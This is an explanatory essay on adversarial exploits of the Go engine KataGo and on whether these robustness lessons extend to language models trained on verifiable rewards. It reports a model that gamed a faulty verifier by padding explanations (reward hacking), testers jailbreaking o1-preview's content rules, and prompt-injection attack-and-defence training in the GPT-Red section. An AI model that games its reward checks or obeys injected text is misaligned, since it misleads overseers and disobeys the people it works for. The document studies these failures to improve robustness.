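The numbers in this example are invented, apart from the 0.08%. Suppose one kind of position appears in one self-play game in a million. The engine estimates its chance of winning there at 99%, but it always loses because its opponent attacks correctly. We measure the error by cross-entropy, as in the earlier discussion of KataGo's forecasts, so each of these games has an error of 4.6. The average error in all other games is 0.4.

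The misjudged position then contributes 0.0000046 to an average error of about 0.4. The upper limit on its error, $L/q_k$, is about 400,000, so the guarantee does not rule out an error of 4.6.

| Games | Share with the misjudged position | Its share of the average error | Its share of the engine's lost games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-play | 0.0001% | 0.0012% | 0.0001% |
| Self-play with 0.08% of games started from it | 0.08% | 0.9% | 0.08% |
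| Against an opponent who always steers there | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Training provides almost no signal to correct the mistake, but an opponent who knows about it wins every game. The middle row uses the share of games that KataGo's developers started from cyclic positions in December 2022. That small share can still have a large effect because it makes the position about 800 times as common.

Tests of playing strength would miss the problem too. Suppose we repaired the engine and played it against the unrepaired version. The position would come up once in a million games, and the repaired engine would win every such game instead of half of them. This would raise its overall win rate from 50% to 50.00005%. We would need about a trillion games to make the random error in the measured win rate as small as that increase.

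If one game in a million contained the misjudged position, about 57 of the 56.6 million games used to train the 2022 network would include it. The ten features Wu lists for rings can combine in 1,024 ways, so the engine would have seen some rings but never most kinds of them. Whether we call this missing experience or bad generalisation depends partly on how finely we divide the positions.

The example also assumes that the self-play opponent attacks correctly, but KataGo's opponent is a copy of KataGo. If the opponent captures the ring only in a fraction $r$ of these games, a forecast of $p$ has an average error of

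$$-(1-r)\ln p - r\ln(1-p)$$

which is lowest at $p = 1 - r$. If the opponent captures the ring once in a hundred games, the best possible forecast is 99%. The engine's forecast is then exactly right for self-play, and its average error in these games is only 0.056, far below the 0.4 in ordinary games. More games of the same kind wouldn't correct the mistake, because self-play doesn't show it to be one. It becomes visible only if search or a different opponent finds the capture more often.

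### Does capability bring robustness?

Wang and colleagues tested whether improving a system's average performance also improves its worst-case performance. If it did, making systems more capable would eventually make them robust too. They conclude that it doesn't always, and that robustness needs a dedicated effort.

The choice of Go makes the result more persuasive. KataGo is superhuman by a wide margin, and its opponents in training are always trying to win, so Wang and colleagues thought its average performance should be a good guide to its worst. They also point out that search is an elaborate way for a system to check its own work, which people had proposed as a way to make other AI systems more reliable. Many Go enthusiasts and professionals had played and studied with KataGo since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, no one had exploited these weaknesses. In Scientific American's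 *Can AI Be Superhuman?*, MIT computer scientist Stephen Casper called the later defence experiments some of the strongest evidence so far that it is hard to make advanced models behave robustly.

One good counterexample refutes the claim that capability always brings robustness, but capability may still contribute to it. More search lowers the adversaries' win rates, and attacking a strong engine takes far more computing than was needed for the simple programs that beat early networks that played without search. Wang and colleagues also accept that Go engines might be unusually vulnerable and suggest testing strong systems in other games.

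Gleave and colleagues treat Timbers and colleagues' attack on a replica of AlphaZero as strong evidence that the whole AlphaZero approach is vulnerable. Because two teams succeeded against different systems, the vulnerability is probably not an accident of KataGo's code. But Timbers and colleagues' attack worked less often, and it is unclear how it won. If it relied on early passing, for example, it would be evidence of a much shallower flaw than the one the cyclic attack exploits.

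### Could the mistakes run out?

A more hopeful view comes from the post, probably by Wu, that compared KataGo with image classifiers in *Potential rank inflation on OGS or How To Beat KataGo*. If every exploit belongs to a clear category, an engine might learn the categories one by one until no obvious exploits are left.

The post also gives a reason to think the errors come from a missing concept rather than from a collection of unrelated bad positions. An engine that lacks a concept makes mistakes in both directions. For example, engines that misread ladders sometimes start ladders that fail and sometimes try to escape ladders that work. Another member of the thread had noticed something similar with rings. KataGo usually neglected its own endangered ring, but in one game it failed to capture a large adversary group when it could have. If one missing concept explains both mistakes, learning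 it should correct both.

*There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* described two possibilities in February 2023. KataGo might almost have the right concepts, with a bug or two that further training could remove. Or it might have so many errors that, however many the developers fixed, someone could always train a new adversary. The author hoped later research would show which was true.

The results since then fall between these possibilities. Attacks on the retrained networks added only one new category, the gift attack, so the list of categories may well be short. But by May 2024, after 1.4 years of training on ring positions, KataGo still hadn't finished learning the category that was already known. So far, the variety of cases within one category has been a bigger obstacle than the number of categories.

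Wang and colleagues saw some reason for optimism because their adversary needed more computing for each gain in win rate against the May 2023 network than against the 2022 network. They thought it plausible that much more adversarial training could make an attack require too much computing to carry out. The May 2024 network is evidence against a steady trend in that direction, because an existing adversary needed only 293 more GPU-days to beat it. But three networks and a handful of adversaries with different training schedules are too few to estimate a trend, which is the kind of measurement Wang and colleagues had called for.

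### Was the result predictable?

The specialists who said it was textbook knowledge that plain self-play can produce exploitable players are right about the theory, since the convergence proofs don't cover the way people train Go engines. Wang and colleagues themselves write that KataGo must have had weak spots, because perfect play is out of reach in a game as complex as Go.

KataGo had never properly learned to defend cyclic groups, unlike the textbook learner in rock-paper-scissors, which cycles through strategies and forgets how to beat earlier ones. Keeping old opponents in training would have helped only if one of them attacked cyclic groups.

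The theory also couldn't predict how serious the weakness would be. It allows for an engine whose only exploits are too deep for any human to find or carry out. Only experiments could establish that KataGo loses to a program that novices can beat, and that a person can copy the program's method.

### Is it fair to attack a player that can't learn?

Victim-play gives the attacker a huge advantage because the adversary plays about a million games against an opponent that never learns from a defeat. One commenter on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* would hesitate to say that someone had beaten the chess champion Magnus Carlsen by querying a simulator of him millions of times and training a program to find a winning line. A frozen copy of any human champion might have weaknesses that no opponent has time to find in a real career.

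A perfect Go player could follow a fixed strategy forever without being exploitable, because both players see the whole position and neither needs to be unpredictable. So an exploit is evidence of a mistake in the player, and freezing the player only makes the mistake easier to find.

The kind of mistake matters more. A human champion who couldn't learn between games would probably lose to some deeply prepared opening, but we wouldn't expect them to let a novice spend a hundred moves surrounding a large group. This is a judgement, because nobody can run that experiment. The attack also didn't require millions of queries to each engine. Pelrine beat Leela Zero with a method he had learned from games against KataGo, and other people beat FineArt, a private engine.

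A related view is that exploits matter little as long as developers keep updating the system, and in Go this argument is strong. After KataGo's developers added an attack to the training, that attack soon stopped working almost entirely. In the nine-round experiment, the defence used about one eighteenth as much computing as the attacks. A lost game also does no lasting damage, and an attacker who has to start again after every update may eventually give up.

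However, updating works only after someone has noticed the problem. Gleave and colleagues suggest that the pass weakness lasted for years because it never affected games between engines and people. Rings became a priority for KataGo's developers only after an adversary had won with them. An update also doesn't prevent the first loss. That is acceptable in a board game, but Wang and colleagues give automated trading and self-driving cars as examples of systems where a similar failure could be disastrous. The protection that continual updating offers therefore depends on how quickly people would notice a failure and how much harm it would do before then.

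### Is any Go engine superhuman?

*There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* claims that an engine isn't really superhuman if strong amateurs can beat it. An earlier title went further and called Go "unsolved". Several commenters objected because a game is solved only when someone knows the result of perfect play, and nobody has ever known that for full-size Go. The author replied that people often say "solved" to mean that programs play better than humans, and agreed to change the title.

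The author argues that the match score determines which player is stronger, however the winner prepared. But calling an engine "superhuman" compares it with people in general, not just with the other player in a match, so we need to say which opponents count.

Average strength depends on who turns up to play. If $d(\sigma)$ is the share of games against opponent $\sigma$, an engine $\pi$ has an average result of

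$$A(\pi) = \sum_\sigma d(\sigma)\,u(\pi,\sigma)$$

where $u$ is the average result against that opponent. Against people who play ordinary Go, KataGo with enough search does much better than any human could. Suppose it wins 99% of those games, and 2.7% against opponents as effective as the original adversary. More than half of its opponents would have to use the exploit before KataGo won fewer than half its games. A ranking based on ordinary matches would hardly change if one opponent in a thousand knew the trick.

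Worst-case strength is the lowest result against any possible opponent, $\min_\sigma u(\pi,\sigma)$. This has the same drawback as exploitability, because a perfect player might give KataGo and the human champion equally bad scores. Comparing engines and people against the same imperfect opponent is more useful. KataGo is not superhuman against every opponent, since with 4,096 visits it won 27 of 1,000 games against the cyclic adversary, while Tony Wang, a novice, won both of his.

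The researchers now qualify the word "superhuman". Adam Gleave told Scientific American that his team had started saying "typically superhuman", and Wu described strong Go engines as "superhuman on average" but not "in the worst cases". These descriptions fit the evidence better than calling the engines superhuman without qualification or saying that none are. Saying only that KataGo isn't superhuman would leave out that even the best professionals can't beat it at full strength in an ordinary even game.

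Tseng and colleagues' definition of human robustness makes the worst-case claim more precise. The engines they tested fail its easiest version, in which an amateur has to turn a lost game into a win. Stricter versions would let a professional or a world champion take over from the engine, or require that the person couldn't improve the score by more than, say, five points.

The definition always refers to a specified set of opponents. Tseng and colleagues show why with an imaginary opponent that plays far better than the engine but resigns as soon as it detects a human. Against that opponent, any person would do better than any engine, however well the engine played. A fair test therefore has to exclude opponents that reward a player simply for being human. People beat the cyclic adversary by defending their groups, so this rule doesn't exclude it.

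### What does an amateur's better judgement say about human feedback?

Tseng and colleagues say that an amateur can defend against their attacks virtually 100% of the time, counting only deliberate defences. Some beginners occasionally stop the attack by accident because they waste moves capturing stones that are already dead, but they lose this protection as they improve and drop the habit. The amateur's advantage over KataGo is more reliable because it comes from understanding the position.

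So a reward computed without error can leave an engine with worse judgement than an ordinary person in some positions, even when it plays better than everyone on average. People who know the game can still notice mistakes that training has not corrected, as they had already done with ladders and the flying dagger. Huan Zhang, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, warned in Scientific American against concluding that humans will keep important cognitive advantages over AI for long. He thought the more important lesson was that we don't fully understand the systems we build.

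None of this shows that people should supply the reward instead. KataGo evaluates most positions far better than an amateur does, so an engine that learned from amateur ratings would probably be much weaker overall. Nobody has compared how well engines trained on human ratings and engines trained on wins handle cyclic groups. People also can't be relied on to spot every error. When Lan and colleagues tested engines that used search, their three amateurs recognised the induced mistakes only 70% of the time.

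The amateur in Tseng and colleagues' definition also gets help that a real supervisor would lack, because an observer who knows everything about the game chooses when to hand over. Without that help, the main difficulty is finding the position. In the toy example, a person reviewing random self-play games at ten minutes each would need more than 80 working years, on average, to reach the first game with the misjudged position. If an adversary had already found the position, the same person could probably recognise the mistake within minutes.

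Training on human feedback can fail in a similar way. People can't rate every action of a system in training, so developers often train a second network to predict their ratings and use its predictions as the reward. Gleave and colleagues warn that a system could then earn high ratings by exploiting the second network's mistakes instead of doing the task. KataGo's value head is also a learned evaluator, and the adversary wins by steering KataGo into positions that the value head evaluates badly. Even if every human rating is correct, the network trained on those ratings still has to generalise to actions that nobody rated.

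The repairs to KataGo used human judgement more narrowly. People chose or wrote many of the starting positions, but the rules still determined who won. This was enough to stop the known attacks. People only had to recognise a kind of position that was too rare in KataGo's own games, and didn't need to play better than KataGo in general.

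## Does the lesson carry over to language models trained on checkable answers?

Developers also use automatic rewards to train language models, the networks behind chatbots, after the models have learned to continue text written mostly by people. In reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model writes several answers to a question. A program called the verifier gives each answer a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if not, as *ReSyn* (2026) describes, and training then makes the rewarded answers more likely. The verifier might run tests on code, check a proof or compare a number with the known solution. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists game results among these rewards, so KataGo's training is of the same type.

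A common version, which Pang and Wang (2026), in *Not All Reasoning Generalizes*, use in their experiments, compares the model's answers to the same question. Training weights answer $i$, with reward $r_i$, by

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma_r}$$

where $\bar{r}$ and $\sigma_r$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards for that question. If two of eight answers are correct, each correct one gets a weight of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all eight are correct, or all eight wrong, the rewards don't differ and the question teaches the model nothing. So the model learns only from training questions that it sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong.

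### How close is the comparison?

KataGo misjudged cyclic groups even though its win signal was correct. This is a counterexample to the claim in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* that verifiable rewards can fail only if the model finds incorrect answers that pass the check. A verifier checks only answers to questions included in training, just as the win signal scored only the games KataGo played in training.

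Unlike KataGo, which started with random parameters, a language model has already read a vast amount of text before the rewards begin. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) looked at questions from a hard mathematics competition that the models solved less than 5% of the time. Without reinforcement learning, the model reached the right answer at least once on seven of them. One case was ambiguous, and for five of the other six, at least one solution used valid reasoning. The model with reinforcement learning solved six such questions, four of them with valid reasoning. A situation that is rare in reward training may therefore be familiar to the model from the text it has read.

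Most checkable tasks also have no opponent. KataGo's opponent at least tries to win, but a mathematics problem doesn't change in response to the model's weaknesses. Some developers let one model write tasks for another to solve, but *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) warns that this is unlike a two-player zero-sum game. The task writer has a strategy that works best whatever the solver does, so it is undesirable to let the two explore the rules fully.

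A verifier can also be wrong, unlike a program that counts a finished Go board. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) tested models that had learned to explain decisions by citing the features behind them. One had exploited a faulty verifier by padding its explanations. On real policies it had never seen, this model still cited nearly everything. It found 96.5% of the relevant features, but only 70.2% of what it cited was relevant. It still had the highest combined score of all the models tested, so the padding was not apparent from that score alone.

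Many requests have no checkable answer. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) found that the gains from a verifier level off on open-ended tasks, and that further gains require a reward model, the kind of network that scores answers in training on human feedback.

### How far do the Go results reach?

Tseng and colleagues argue that robustness will probably be even harder to achieve in open-ended applications than in Go. They present their results as evidence that superhuman average performance and simple defences won't be enough for robustness in other domains.

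All their victims play Go, so the data directly support this claim only for that game. Extending it to language models assumes that Go engines are easier to defend, which is true only in some respects. An attacker can write far more prompts than there are legal moves on a board. But a Go engine has to respond to every move, while a language model can refuse a suspicious request or ask a person for help. Its operator can also block some inputs before they reach it. The Go results are a good reason to test language models for similar failures, but they don't show how common such failures are. Tseng and colleagues recommend systematic tests in other fields.

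### Do the gains survive unfamiliar problems?

Pang and Wang's experiment is the closest parallel to KataGo's failure. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open language model, to find several inputs that make a function produce a given output. The model is given the output and the code of the function, which turns one string of digits into another. The verifier runs the function on each proposed input. The 50,000 training tasks used 18 functions and outputs of four to six digits, and each task required two inputs.

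Suppose a function replaces each digit with its remainder after division by 5, and the output is 3142. The first digit of the input must be 3 or 8, the second 1 or 6, the third 4 or 9, and the fourth 2 or 7. Any combination works, so there are 16 answers. Pang and Wang call this step-by-step method derivation. The alternative, enumeration, is to guess whole strings and test them. There are 10,000 strings of four digits, so a random guess has a 1 in 625 chance of being right. For a ten-digit output, the chance is about 1 in 9.8 million.

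After training, the model scored about 90% on six functions it had not trained on, and it used derivation in 85% of its responses. Its score stayed above 80% when it had to find three to six answers, but fell to 6% on functions whose inputs and outputs differ in length. It used derivation in fewer than half of its responses on those functions and on two sets of tasks with longer outputs. In most of the failures, it kept guessing until it reached its length limit.

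The verifier was correct throughout, and the model hadn't found a way to cheat it. As in Go, good results on familiar problems did not carry over to unfamiliar ones with the same rules. But KataGo probably never learned a correct way to judge large rings, whereas this model had learned a working method but often stopped using it.

Pang and Wang then replaced half the training tasks with functions that have only one correct input. These tasks resemble the tests less, because the tests ask for several answers. Even so, the model used derivation almost twice as often on the unfamiliar problems and solved many more of them.

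Their explanation is that guessing works less often when only one answer is right. In the four-digit example, a random guess would succeed once in 10,000 tries instead of once in 625, so the rewards favour derivation more clearly. KataGo's training had a similar problem, because in most games a faulty way of judging groups earned the same result as a correct one. Although the model used derivation most often when single-answer tasks made up three quarters of the training, it solved fewer problems, because it had less practice at finding several answers and made arithmetic errors.

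This repair improved the model's results on kinds of problems it hadn't been trained on, which KataGo's retraining did much less reliably. However, the tests were fixed sets of problems, and no one trained an opponent to search for functions on which the repaired model still fails. KataGo's repairs also looked successful until someone trained a new adversary.

*VAR-MATH* (2025) also tested this by changing the numbers in competition mathematics problems and measuring whether models could solve the different versions consistently. Models of about seven billion parameters that had gone through reinforcement learning did much worse on the altered problems. But so did Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model for such training, which fell from 36.9% to 2.0% on one competition set. The fragility may therefore come from earlier training, including copies of the original problems in the training text. The strongest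 models in the comparison, such as DeepSeek-R1, lost less than 5% on the same set.

Other experiments found that gains do transfer. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) trained a model to find counterexamples to mathematical claims, then tested it on 500 ordinary mathematics problems. The score rose from 13% to 55% after the model imitated examples, and to 65% after reinforcement learning. Much of the first increase came from learning to write answers in a format the test could read, so the last ten points are better evidence of improved reasoning. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) trained a coding model on 1,700 tasks and compared its work on six outside benchmarks before and after training. It concludes that the model mainly learned "a way of finishing work" rather than new knowledge of a subject.

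The mixed results fit what the theory can guarantee. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) derives a bound on a model's performance on a new range of problems, but the bound requires labelled examples from that range. The uncertainty shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, so halving it takes four times as many. An attacker can choose problems outside any range the developers have sampled, where the bound doesn't apply.

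### Do size and longer reasoning help?

Larger models are not reliably harder to attack. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) tested models on classification tasks such as detecting spam. At every model size studied, an increase in computing power helped attackers more than the same increase helped defenders who trained their models on attacks. The paper also found signs that defenders who train larger models this way could gain the advantage in the long run. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) compared reward models with one, three and eight billion parameters. The three-billion-parameter model was generally the most robust, and one kind of attack worked better as model size increased.

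The evidence for longer reasoning is more encouraging. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) attacked o1-preview and o1-mini, two early OpenAI reasoning models that write out intermediate steps before they answer. Neither had special training against these attacks. On tasks with a clear right answer, such as arithmetic with misleading text in the prompt, the attacks usually became less successful as the models reasoned for longer, and often failed almost completely.

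Forty human testers also tried to make o1-preview break its content rules, without knowing how much reasoning it was using. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest of five reasoning settings, 15.6 to 16.8 at the middle three, and 22.6 at the highest. Longer reasoning gave little protection when the rules were unclear, because attackers could find requests that did not clearly break them. This problem does not arise in Go, where the rules always determine who won.

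*Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (2025) also found that longer reasoning made models more robust, on average, across 12 open reasoning models. But this benefit depends on the intermediate steps staying hidden. If attackers can use those steps, longer reasoning exposes more of them and makes the models less robust.

Search plays a similar role in Go to longer reasoning in language models, but it helped less against the cyclic adversary, which still won most of its games when KataGo used ten million visits. Part of the difference may be that the Go adversary had trained against a victim that searched deeply, while many of Zaremba and colleagues' attacks were fixed in advance or got at most 25 attempts. Their attacks that optimised the input with access to the model's internals also became weaker with longer reasoning, but a large enough attack remained quite effective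 at every setting they tested.

### Training attackers and defenders together

The best counterexample to the failed repairs in Go comes from OpenAI. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) trained an attacking model and a group of defending models together. Most of the work concerns prompt injection, in which text from an untrusted source, such as a web page or an email, is written to make the model disobey the people it works for. Defenders were rewarded for ignoring the text and completing their original task. This training used about as much computing power as the reinforcement learning for OpenAI's recent GPT-5 models. The team then used the resulting attacks to train GPT-5.6, then its latest model.

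To test the defence, the researchers trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of a set of attacks and kept the stronger half for testing. They also left whole datasets and one field, coding with software tools, out of the training. GPT-5.6 resisted more than half of the attacks in these held-out tests, and 89% in the best case. In a separate exercise with new scenarios, fewer than 4% of attacks succeeded, although the attacking model could query GPT-5.6 and revise its attempts. After a person corrected one grading error, the success rate for a collection of human-written attacks was zero.

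In smaller experiments, defenders improved faster and further against an attacker that was also learning than against a fixed one. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) reports a similar benefit from training an attacker and a defender together, though only for attacks in readable language. It also reports that the attacker needed to be a separate model with no shared parameters. This fits the suspicion that self-play failed to expose KataGo's weakness partly because both players used the same network.

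Wallace and colleagues' method may also have done better than the nine rounds in Go because it produced more varied attacks. Their early runs with a single defender often settled on a narrow class of attacks, much as every adversary in the nine rounds captured rings. They therefore used many defenders with different weaknesses and a broad range of tasks. The comparison isn't exact, because resisting a prompt injection mainly requires the model to recognise whose instructions to follow, while defending a ring requires judging the position accurately.

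These are OpenAI's own tests. Training a new adversary against the finished engine exposed weaknesses in the Go defences, but Wallace and colleagues describe no attacker that trained further against the finished GPT-5.6. They call robustness "far from solved".

### Other self-play agents

Self-play agents for other games can be brittle too. In *When Actions Disappear*, Kujur (2026) trained an attacker to remove some of a player's legal moves in small poker and grid games. In the largest poker game, where the player under attack could face 5,531 situations, that player normally lost 0.09 points per hand. The player lost 0.63 points when moves were removed at random and 3.00 when the attacker chose them, which is 4.8 times the loss from random removal. On a 5-by-5 grid where one player chases another, the attacker's choices did 1.9 times as much damage as random removal.

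This attacker can take legal moves away from an agent, which no Go player can do to an opponent. KataGo loses because it fails to choose a good move when one is available. Even a perfect player would do worse without its best moves, so Kujur's results don't show that self-play taught the agents a faulty rule. They do show that the agents' results depend heavily on a few decisions that an attacker can learn to find. In a closer parallel, Samvelyan (2024) found weaknesses in trained players of simulated football by searching for situations they handle badly (*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*).

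### What nobody has tested

A closer test of the Go lesson would start with a finished model trained on checkable answers. Researchers would train a second model to write solvable problems that the first gets wrong, with a verifier to confirm the answers. The result would match the one in Go only if people with ordinary skill in the subject found these problems easy and the first model still could not solve close variants after retraining on them. No one appears to have published such a test on a leading language model.

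It is also unclear whether training on verifiable rewards makes a model more or less fragile. To find out, researchers would have to attack the same model before and after this training, giving the attacker equal resources each time. *PerMix-RLVR* (2026) notes that research on verifiable rewards has focused on average performance and data efficiency, with comparatively little work on the effects of systematically changing the prompt.
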